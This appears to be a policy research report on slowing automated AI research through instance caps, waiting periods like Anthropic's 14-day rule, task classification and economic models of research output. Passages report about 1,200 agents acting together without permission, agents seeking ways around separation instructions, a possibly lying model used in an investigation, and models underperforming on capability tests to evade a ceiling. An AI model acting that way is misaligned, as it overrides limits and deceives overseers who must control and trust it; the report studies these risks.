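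The interviewees assumed that the company had enough extra compute to run all the copies. A real developer under a limit on instances could move chips from agents to experiments, as it could under a compute cap that covered only agents. A 90% cut in agents could therefore slow research by much less than 90%.

Speeding up each worker may do more than adding workers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that making research labour five times as fast would double the pace of AI progress. By the same account, doubling the pace would take a speedup of about eight times under the AI Futures Project's model. Both figures are far more optimistic than the low end of the range in the Forethought interviews, where 900 times the labour, including a thirtyfold gain in speed, would only double the pace.

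Some evidence suggests that developers have not yet reached the point of diminishing returns. METR did not see significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, according to a passage thezvi quotes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. But METR's view changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its current assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how well supported the finding is.

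Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. A regulator could use that number to judge a proposed limit, because a limit above it or slightly below it would do little to slow the developer's research.

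Limiting the number of instances is a weak way to slow research, but as a safety measure it takes fairly little progress away from developers. A developer that would fight a 90% cut in research compute might accept a 90% cut in instances if it lost only a small part of its progress.

### How much agent work people can review

One safety argument for a limit is that people need time to check what agents do. Chan and colleagues distinguish the oversight AI research needs from the oversight it gets. Automated researchers can widen this gap by producing more experiments, code and decisions per hour that someone should review. They may also leave fewer human researchers to do the reviewing, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. However, agents leave extensive records, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept.

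Anthropic relies heavily on automated review of its AI agents. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action by the agents before it takes effect. In August, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system looks at the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those.

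A regulator could base the limit on the number of people available to review the agents' work. If all 100,000 transcripts flagged each week came from the 30,000 agents, each agent would produce about 3.3 a week. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per transcript, they can read 160 in a forty-hour week, so reading all 100,000 would take 625 reviewers. A developer with 100 reviewers could read 16,000, enough for about 4,800 agents. The limit would have a clear basis, and the developer could raise it by hiring more reviewers. However, the developer would also have a reason to make its monitor flag fewer transcripts, so the regulator would have to fix the standard for flagging in advance.

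Like the limits on research, a cap on the number of instances also needs a limit on how fast each instance runs, because agents running ten times as fast would produce about ten times as many transcripts to review. Even at normal speed, 3,000 agents would make around 100 million decisions a month if Anthropic's figures scaled down evenly, so people would still review only a small sample.

Running many agents at once is also dangerous in itself, because they can act together. About 1,200 OpenAI agents did so without permission in the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because they considered manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they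 had. They found the model unreliable for this kind of work and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

A limit of 10,000 instances would have allowed a group eight times that size. To reduce this danger, a regulator would do better to limit how many agents may exchange messages or share files and memory. Under a limit of 100, for example, a developer could run 30,000 agents in 300 separate groups. The developer would have to separate the groups with technical barriers, since agents may look for ways around an instruction to stay apart. The groups would also repeat more of one another's work, so research would be slower than if the same number of agents could work together.

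## Restricting which models may do which research tasks

A regulator could restrict particular models or tasks instead of limiting the number of instances. A limit on instances applies equally to a model that finished training yesterday and one that staff have used for a year. The newer model probably contributes more to research, and its developer has had less time to learn how it behaves.

### From approved tasks to a ban on AI assistance

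The mildest rule is a list of tasks, which could build on the lists of permitted actions that Chan and colleagues propose. A developer might let agents fix bugs on their own but require a person to approve any change to a training run. If agents may do only what is on the list, someone has to make a decision about every new kind of work. A list that names only forbidden tasks avoids this, but it lets agents do everything else, including risky work that nobody foresaw.

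Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, lean towards restricting only the most dangerous work. They would define in advance the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They prefer narrow restrictions partly because they are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

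A stricter rule would bar a model from all capability research but exempt safety and security work. The developer could then still use its best model to find security holes or study the model's own faults. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It also suggests allowing safety research only on the compute whose results the developer must publish.

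A waiting period applies the same restriction for a set time after training. The AI Futures Project's best guess is nine months, so only AIs that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. The rule would cover any AI, so a developer could not get around it by renting a rival's newer model. The public would probably get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them for AI research, which would give society more time to respond. The rule would also delay when research agents become capable enough to sabotage the work or train the next model to share their goals.

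However, a nine-month rule would not return research to humans. If it were in force in February 2027, Anthropic could still use the models that were writing more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026.

A capability ceiling would bar any model above a fixed level from AI research, however old the model was. The regulator might set the level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls this a freeze and a rule like the nine-month one a lag. The best permitted model improves over time under a lag, but stays the same under a freeze until the regulator raises the ceiling. The AI Futures Project thinks a single country could keep a fixed ceiling only if it were fairly high.

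A ceiling also gives developers a reason to make their models perform badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on research tasks to see whether its score jumps, and by having AI search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to underperform. A version of the lag that elifland and romeo mention also depends on measured capability. It would let developers use models no more capable than the ones they had trained a given number of months earlier, so they could switch to a new model that was cheaper to run but no better at research.

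The strictest rule would ban all AI assistance with AI research. It would still be a partial limit, because a developer's finance team could keep using AI and human researchers could keep running experiments. But it would disrupt training, since developers use language models to filter training data and grade solutions. AI companies have also used AI for years to speed up the mathematical operations their chips perform. A regulator that exempted these routine uses would again have to write a list of approved tasks.

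### Anthropic's 14-day rule and the proposed law

Anthropic announced its own waiting period on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier (the highest level of AI capability so far), Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Security, safety and alignment work (getting a model to behave as its developer intends) are exempt. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a model may do this exempt work only once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Older models can continue capability research throughout the 14 days.

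The 14 days start when training ends, so the rule would cover models that Anthropic never sells, such as the three it finished between July and October. Anthropic may lengthen the period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It could also drop the rule, since Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

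Amodei wants a way to slow AI development without stopping it. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November 2026, he rejected a complete stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

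The November essay also proposes a legal waiting period, in a passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum that ranges from AI helping with routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, to models building their own successors without any human involvement or understanding. He says AI cannot do the latter yet but may be able to in the near future, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it. He wants "a principled way to draw a line" somewhere between these two extremes.

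Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. During the wait, companies could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Diario TI reports that this proposal also exempts safety work, and that the law would apply only to frontier companies. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would also give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

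A waiting period limits how often a new model can start improving its successors, but once the 90 days were over, the rule would allow the model to build its successor without any human involvement. Amodei's other proposals would have to prevent that. They include compulsory risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and a government power to block either step.

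### When the wait starts and which models it covers

A rule that takes effect when training ends has to define when that is. Developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and a late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model. If the rule covered only finished models, a developer could use a late checkpoint for research while training continued, or delay declaring training finished.

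annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, avoids this problem by giving each checkpoint its own wait. Before testing a checkpoint, the developer sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the exact weights. For a set number of days after that, the developer may use the checkpoint internally only for safety testing. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so an auditor can later confirm that the model in use is the one that completed its wait. annawang suggests starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or when a task runs for a long time.

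The developer may keep training a checkpoint while it waits. annawang considered blocking further training too, but thinks this would encourage developers to test fewer checkpoints. It would also create an overhang, because researchers would keep finding better methods while training was paused, and the developer could then use them all at once.

The rule also has to define which models are new enough to need a wait. annawang would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. Suppose the threshold is a 5% improvement and each new model is 2% better than the one before. If the rule compared each model with its immediate predecessor, none of them would ever have to wait. Compared with the last model that waited, the third is about 6% better, so it would have to wait. A minimum capability level would exempt small,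 harmless models, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

annawang also allows for emergencies. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it, the auditor could release that one checkpoint early for that purpose only.

### Why a waiting period binds hardest when progress is fast

The effect of a waiting period depends on how long a developer takes to build each generation of models. To simplify, suppose that work on each generation cannot start until the previous one's wait ends. The table shows the total time per generation and how much the wait adds.

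| Time to build a generation | 14-day wait | 90-day wait | 270-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days (+8%) | 270 days (+50%) | 450 days (+150%) |
| 30 days | 44 days (+47%) | 120 days (+300%) | 300 days (+900%) |

As progress speeds up and each generation takes less time to build, a fixed wait takes up a larger share of the time between generations. Even if AI could build a new generation instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion may accept such a rule, because it will slow progress very little if they are right.

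Developers would have a reason to build fewer generations of models and make each one a bigger improvement. They would spend less time waiting, but human researchers would have to assess larger jumps in capability.

The table overstates the delay because the developer continues its research during the wait, using the best model it is still allowed to use. It loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided. If the new model makes research 20% faster, then in 90 days with the old model the developer does as much as it would have done in 75 days with the new one, so the 90-day wait delays its research by 15 days. A 14-day wait would delay it by a little over two days.

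This loss also grows when generations come quickly. A 90-day wait puts researchers half a generation further behind the newest model if each generation takes 180 days to build, but three generations further behind if each takes 30 days. If each generation makes research 20% faster, research in the 30-day case would start out about 42% slower than with the newest model.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Each delay is only two or three times the length of a single wait because the models already in use are only slightly behind the new ones. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, his lower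 figure of 60 days would add about four months.

Lifland reports similar results for two earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day rule, if the company followed it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from wide ranges. Lifland also modelled the longer wait generously, as if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and used the same model as Gould and Bostock, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

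The AI Futures Project expects the nine-month rule to allow faster progress than its own compute floors would while AI is less capable, and slower progress later. elifland and romeo tentatively think compute caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long term.

### Sorting ten research tasks

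Most of these rules require someone to decide whether a task counts as capability research. Anthropic's rule covers research meant to make later models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead judge research by its effects, counting any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They proposed this test for a compute cap, but a reviewer could also use it to decide what a new model may do during its wait.

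The table applies both tests to ten tasks. "Yes" means that the new model may do the task during its wait.

| Task | Judged by purpose | Judged by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Write a faster training kernel, the low-level code that runs training calculations on a chip | No | No |
| Remove low-quality text from training data | No | No |
| Create coding exercises for reinforcement learning | No | No |
| Remove instructions for biological weapons from training data | Yes | Yes |
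| Fix a security flaw in the system that stores model weights | Yes | Yes |
| Test whether a model deceives its supervisors | Yes | Yes |
| Build an interpretability tool, which helps researchers see how a model reaches its answers | Yes | Depends |
| Train a model to follow instructions more reliably | Depends | No |
| Measure how well a model writes code | Depends | No |
| Fix a bug in the software that schedules experiments | Depends | No |

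The tests give the same result for the first six tasks, though some of these still need care. Larsen and Dean list data filtering as typical capability work, so a reviewer who followed their list mechanically would forbid the weapons filter, even though removing weapons instructions does not make a model more capable. To avoid this mistake, the reviewer would have to know what the filter removes.

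The interpretability tool is harder to classify. A safety team might build it to find signs of deception, and a training team might then use it to find out why a model is bad at mathematics. A rule based on purpose would let the new model build the tool, even though the training team would also benefit. If the rule were based on effect, the reviewer would have to predict how people will use a tool that does not exist yet. The developer could let the new model build the tool but keep the tool from capability researchers until the wait is over. This would be simple for a separate program but much harder for an idea, because researchers cannot forget what they learned from a safety experiment before starting on the next model.

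The purpose of the last three tasks depends on who requests them. A coding test can show that a model is becoming dangerous at hacking, or which of two training methods works better. The bug fix helps every experiment on the system, including safety experiments. If the rule is based on purpose, a researcher can often get permission by describing the work differently. A rule based on effects is harder to evade but forbids a lot of useful safety work.

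Larsen and Dean admit that the boundary has no crisp definition and many edge cases, but they argue that its exact position matters little, provided that developers cannot use the permitted work to gain much capability. A reviewer could therefore concentrate on the largest projects and accept some mistakes on small ones. This works better for a compute cap than for a waiting period, because a small job uses little of a compute allowance, but during a waiting period one good idea from a new model could improve a whole training run.

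Reviewers would also have to look at whole projects, not just individual requests, because a researcher could split work on a faster training kernel into twenty small programming jobs, none of which mentioned training. The agent doing one job might see only a request to multiply two tables of numbers more quickly, which could equally be for a safety monitor.

With tens of thousands of agents at work, people could not sort every task. Larsen and Dean would use a mix of AI and human classification. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors could learn to recognise AI research "with some iteration". Neither gives an error rate for this sorting. A trial could produce one by having two groups of reviewers independently sort the same sample of real tasks, then comparing their answers.

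### Objections to the 14-day rule and the proposed law

Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the exemption therefore depends on where the company draws the line. The writer, who works with coding agents every day, says one of them twice ignored a written rule in capital letters, and compares the 14-day rule to such an instruction. Anthropic could address part of this problem by enforcing the rule in software, for example by blocking capability teams' accounts from using the new model for 14 days. That would not help with researchers who do both safety and capability work. Diario TI reports that Amodei agrees self-regulation is not enough and wants compliance to be compulsory. That would require a law that does not exist yet.

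Outsiders also cannot see whether Anthropic follows the rule. Amodei proposes giving embedded auditors roughly the same access as an employee, so they can confirm that safety practices work as the company describes. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. However, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says AI companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

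Even good access to a company's known systems may not be enough to verify that it follows a restriction. Larsen and Dean warn that a company could comply on most of its compute, then break the restriction on the rest and hide or misreport that compute. They conclude that rules on how developers use their models also benefit from verified records of all compute. A waiting period therefore does not avoid the accounting that a compute cap needs.

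Another complaint is that 14 days is too short. Amodei replies that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately. Lifland calls the 14-day rule "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful practice for a longer wait, but would go beyond even 90 days. A test of how a new model's agents behave over a two-week project would take up the whole 14 days, leaving no time to study the results or fix anything. The main argument for 14 days is therefore that it lets Anthropic find out where the rule fails before a law requires a longer wait.

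Another worry is that regulators could misuse their power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports this objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects that companies with large legal teams would write the rules aimed at them and use those rules to shut out competitors.

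Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process when they decide to block a model, so that they cannot do so arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland accepts that disputed judgements are unavoidable but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. A fixed waiting period leaves officials less room for abuse than a power to block individual models, because every frontier company would wait the same number of days. It would also do little to shut out smaller competitors, because the wait would apply only once they reached the frontier.

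The agency's power to decide how long the wait lasts is easier to abuse. An official who could extend the wait for one company could punish that company or help its rivals. The law could prevent this by requiring any extension to apply to every frontier company and to expire after a set time unless the agency publicly renewed it. The agency would still have to decide which models are capable enough to need a wait, so it should publish the test and the threshold before it knows which company's model will cross the threshold first.

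## Estimating how much a cap slows AI research

A developer that loses 90% of its research agents will probably see its research fall by less than 90%, because its experiments can continue and its staff can take over some of the agents' work. How much it slows down depends on how well the inputs to research can replace one another, and economists have a standard formula for such questions.

### A formula for research output

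AI research needs cognitive labour, such as choosing ideas, writing code and interpreting results, and it needs compute to run experiments. People used to supply all the labour, but inference now supplies a growing part of it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines the two inputs in a formula that economists normally apply to workers and machines:

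Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the amount of cognitive labour. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 2 means progress twice as fast as now. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments matter relative to labour. Forethought assumes α = 0.5. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other.

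If ρ is above 0, labour and compute are substitutes, and a developer with no new chips can keep getting faster by adding labour, for example to design its experiments more carefully. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and more labour helps for a while, but the speed of progress approaches a ceiling that only more compute can raise. If ρ is exactly 0, there is no ceiling, and when labour and compute have equal weights, a hundred times as much labour makes progress ten times as fast.

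With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32, because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving 0.5^−5. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast as today.

### What a tenfold cut does

Suppose a regulator cuts labour to a tenth of today's level and leaves experiments unchanged. With ρ at −0.2, L^ρ rises from 1 to about 1.58, while the term for experiments stays at 1. The average of the two is 1.29, and 1.29 to the power of −5 is about 0.28, so research slows by a factor of about 3.6.

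The developer would use the freed chips for experiments. If it had split its research chips evenly between agents and experiments before the cap, it could nearly double its experiment compute, and research would slow by a factor of only 2.8.

A cut in labour slows research less once labour is plentiful. With 100 times today's labour and the same experiment compute, research would run about six times as fast as today. A tenfold cut in labour would then slow it by a factor of 2.2, while a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow it by a factor of 5.7, almost back to today's pace. On these assumptions, a limit on agents has its largest effect now, and a limit on experiments slows research more as AI labour grows.

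Cutting both inputs tenfold slows research tenfold, however much labour there is, because the formula's output is proportional to its inputs when they change together. Some versions of the formula add a penalty for work that researchers cannot do in parallel, the problem Trammell describes. If progress rose only with the square root of research effort, the same cut would slow it by a factor of about 3.2.

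The slowdown also depends on the weights. If experiments had 70% of the weight instead of half, a tenfold cut in today's labour would slow research by a factor of 2.2, and a tenfold cut in experiments by a factor of 5.6.

These figures treat all labour as AI labour, but people still do some of it. If Anthropic's research staff were right that they produce four times as much with AI as without it, even a complete ban on agents would leave a quarter of today's labour. A 90% cut in agents would leave about a third. The cut would slow research by a factor of 1.8 and the ban by a factor of 2.1, so the cut would achieve most of the ban's slowdown. If the true gain is below fourfold, as Anthropic expects, both slowdowns would be smaller.

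A cap on agents alone would slow research only slightly at the developer with 1,000,000 chips. If it moved 100,000 of its 150,000 agent chips to experiments and training, its research would slow by a factor of about 1.3.

### How well labour and compute replace each other

All of this depends on ρ, which nobody has measured well. According to Forethought, economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. The estimate from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of American manufacturing corresponds to −0.4, which would put the ceiling at about six times today's pace.

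Forethought doubts that compute constrains AI research so tightly. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands. They also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods are closer to 0, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise around whatever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

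More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that efficiency gains do not make more of these possible. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

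Forethought also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because very capable researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. This leaves a likely range for ρ of −0.2 to 0. These estimates are judgements, informed by conversations with AI researchers, in what Forethought calls a rough research note. The worked example uses −0.2, the end of the range at which compute matters most.

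Forethought says the predictions within that range do not differ much until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, so compute would slow an intelligence explosion mainly in its late stages. But the difference matters sooner to someone setting a cap, because with 1,000 times today's labour, the formula gives 32 times today's pace if ρ is 0 and only 10 times if it is −0.2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution between compute and labour at AI companies themselves. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period in which compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee. They measured this response as an elasticity of substitution, the percentage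 by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Compute and labour are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of −0.2 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83.

The simpler version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The other version counts experiments relative to the size of the company's training runs, assuming that developers have to test ideas for large models at close to full scale. These experiments became more expensive over the period, and this version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

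The data behind both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio also fits poorly with Epoch AI's later estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, called the findings inconclusive.

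What to cap depends heavily on who is right. The table shows how many times slower research gets when a regulator cuts one input tenfold, assuming equal weights and no human labour.

| Exponent ρ | Either input cut today | Labour cut after growing 100-fold | Experiments cut after labour has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (elasticity of 2.58) | 2.2 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| −0.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
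| −0.4 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| No substitution | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |

Once AI labour is plentiful, a limit on agents could be the most effective measure available or have no effect, depending on ρ. A limit on experiments is also uncertain, but it works best at the values of ρ where a limit on agents works least. A regulator that does not know ρ should therefore cap all research compute, because cutting both inputs tenfold slows research tenfold in every row of the table.

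In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining, the first main stage of training, that developers used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute went into developing each one. Among the improvements that needed significant resources, the compute used doubled every year. If that trend held, a developer that could use only a tenth as much compute for each experiment would be limited to the scale of experiments from a little over three years earlier. But not every improvement needs much compute, and Barnett is sceptical of relying on compute caps alone.

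Regulators could get better evidence from the developers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. A more expensive option is an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps with AI agents as the additional labour. Managers who knew their answers would help set a cap would have a reason to skew them, so a regulator should trust the experiment more.

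### When research speeds itself up

The formula gives the pace of research at one moment. A regulator also needs to know whether that pace will keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs.

Their test traces a small improvement in software around the feedback loop. More efficient software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort makes software more efficient. Each step has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the result when the cause changes by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. The elasticity of the last step, from research effort to software efficiency, is Forethought's r.

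Cunningham and colleagues set that last elasticity at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by past models, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, if efficiency helps a model as much as additional training compute does. For those 0.065 points to raise research effort by 1%, a full point has to raise it by about 15%.

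For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cannot measure the effect of that one switch, so they look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, productivity has risen by about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

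The fourfold gain is very probably an overestimate, which supports Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. The 15% threshold is less certain. Their summary of the evidence includes an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold each year, not threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would already exceed it. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort achieves less, which would raise the threshold. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

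Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the strength of the loop from the share of research spending that goes to inference. On their upper estimate of how much a better model adds per unit of inference, the loop would pass the threshold once inference reached about half of research spending. On their lower estimate, it would fall just short even at 100%. They found no public data on this share, so a regulator would have to require developers to report it. Once a cap was in force, the share would understate how much agents were worth to a developer, because the developer would be spending less on them than it wanted to.

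A loop below the threshold still speeds up research. If the product is 0.6, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If a cap lowered the product to 0.3, the total would be 1.4%. The doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR found in October 2026 therefore does not show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

### How a cap weakens the loop

While people still do part of the work, a cap on agents weakens the loop by reducing AI's share of the labour. Suppose again that AI supplies three-quarters of it. With ρ at −0.2, making each agent 1% more productive raises total labour by 0.75% and research output by about 0.38%. After a tenfold cut in agents, AI supplies less than a quarter of the remaining labour, and the same improvement raises research output by only 0.13%. If the product had been 1.5, the cut would reduce it to about 0.5, well below the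 threshold. The effect shrinks as agents improve and would disappear once each chip supplied ten times as much AI labour.

Once AI does nearly all the research, a cap on agents no longer works this way. Suppose the product is 1.5 while labour and experiment compute are in today's proportion. With ρ at −0.2, it falls below 1 without any cap once labour has grown 32-fold relative to experiments, because experiments are then so scarce that better agents add little. A tenfold cut in experiment compute would bring this point forward to when labour has grown about threefold, while a tenfold cut in agents would delay it until labour had grown 320-fold. Cutting agents would still slow research at first, but it would leave more room for later acceleration.

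Agents could also become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better models may need more inference compute before they can contribute much to research. If so, a shortage of that compute would weaken the loop even after full automation.

A tenfold cut in both inputs would leave their ratio unchanged. After full automation, the cut would not bring a product of 1.5 below 1, but it would make everything take ten times as long. A month of explosive progress would take ten months, which might give people enough time to notice and respond.

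Revenue creates another loop, because more capable models earn more money to spend on chips and data, which make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can raise the total above 1 even if the software loop alone is too weak. An external-inference floor could strengthen the revenue loop by moving chips to paying customers. If the cap on research is a fixed amount, the developer cannot use the additional chips for research, but if it is a share of total compute, part of every purchase goes to research.

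Research caps also limit training, which reduces capability directly. By the relationship Cunningham and colleagues use, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would score about 15 points lower on Epoch AI's index, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The developer could keep its final training run at full size, but if that run already took a tenth of research compute, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024, a cap that cut research compute to a tenth would leave nothing for experiments.

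A developer might respond to a cap by training smaller models, which is one way a cap could create an overhang. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, progress depends on the ratio of experiment compute to training compute. A developer that cut both by the same proportion could run as many near-frontier experiments as before and keep finding better algorithms. Its models would be weaker while the cap lasted, but it could apply everything it had learned to a much larger model as soon as the cap ended.

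### What the AI Futures model adds

The formula treats labour as a single quantity, so it cannot distinguish a thousand more programmers from one researcher with much better ideas. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model that separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. Later milestones are an AI with the research taste of the best human researcher and, eventually, superintelligence.

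In this model, faster coding matters less and less after the first milestone because the developer runs short of compute for experiments. Better research taste still helps because it gets more progress out of each experiment. The model produces an intelligence explosion if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Some simulations go from full automation of AI research to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration stops until the developer gets more compute.

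The AI Futures Project used this model to simulate its compute floors, assuming they took effect when developers reached the Automated Coder milestone. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. The floors would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capability research, or the equivalent of 10% with the assumed spillover from safety work.

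For the developer with 1,000,000 chips, that would mean 100,000 chips for capability research instead of 600,000. If ρ is −0.2 and people still supply a quarter of today's labour, the simpler formula implies that research would slow by a factor of about four. With no human labour left, the factor would be six. People would do less of the work by the time the floors took effect, so the true factor would probably be between four and six.

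The group also simulated its nine-month rule. Progress is faster at first than under the floors, because the rule doesn't limit research compute, but slower later, when models nine months older than the newest ones are much weaker.

These simulations depend heavily on judgement, because only some of the model's parameters come from data and the rest are what its developers call intuitive guesses. According to the 2025 description, the model also leaves out any shift towards research that needs less compute. One of the forecasters therefore predicts somewhat faster progress after the Automated Coder than the model does. A compute cap would encourage this shift, so the model may overstate how much the floors would slow progress.

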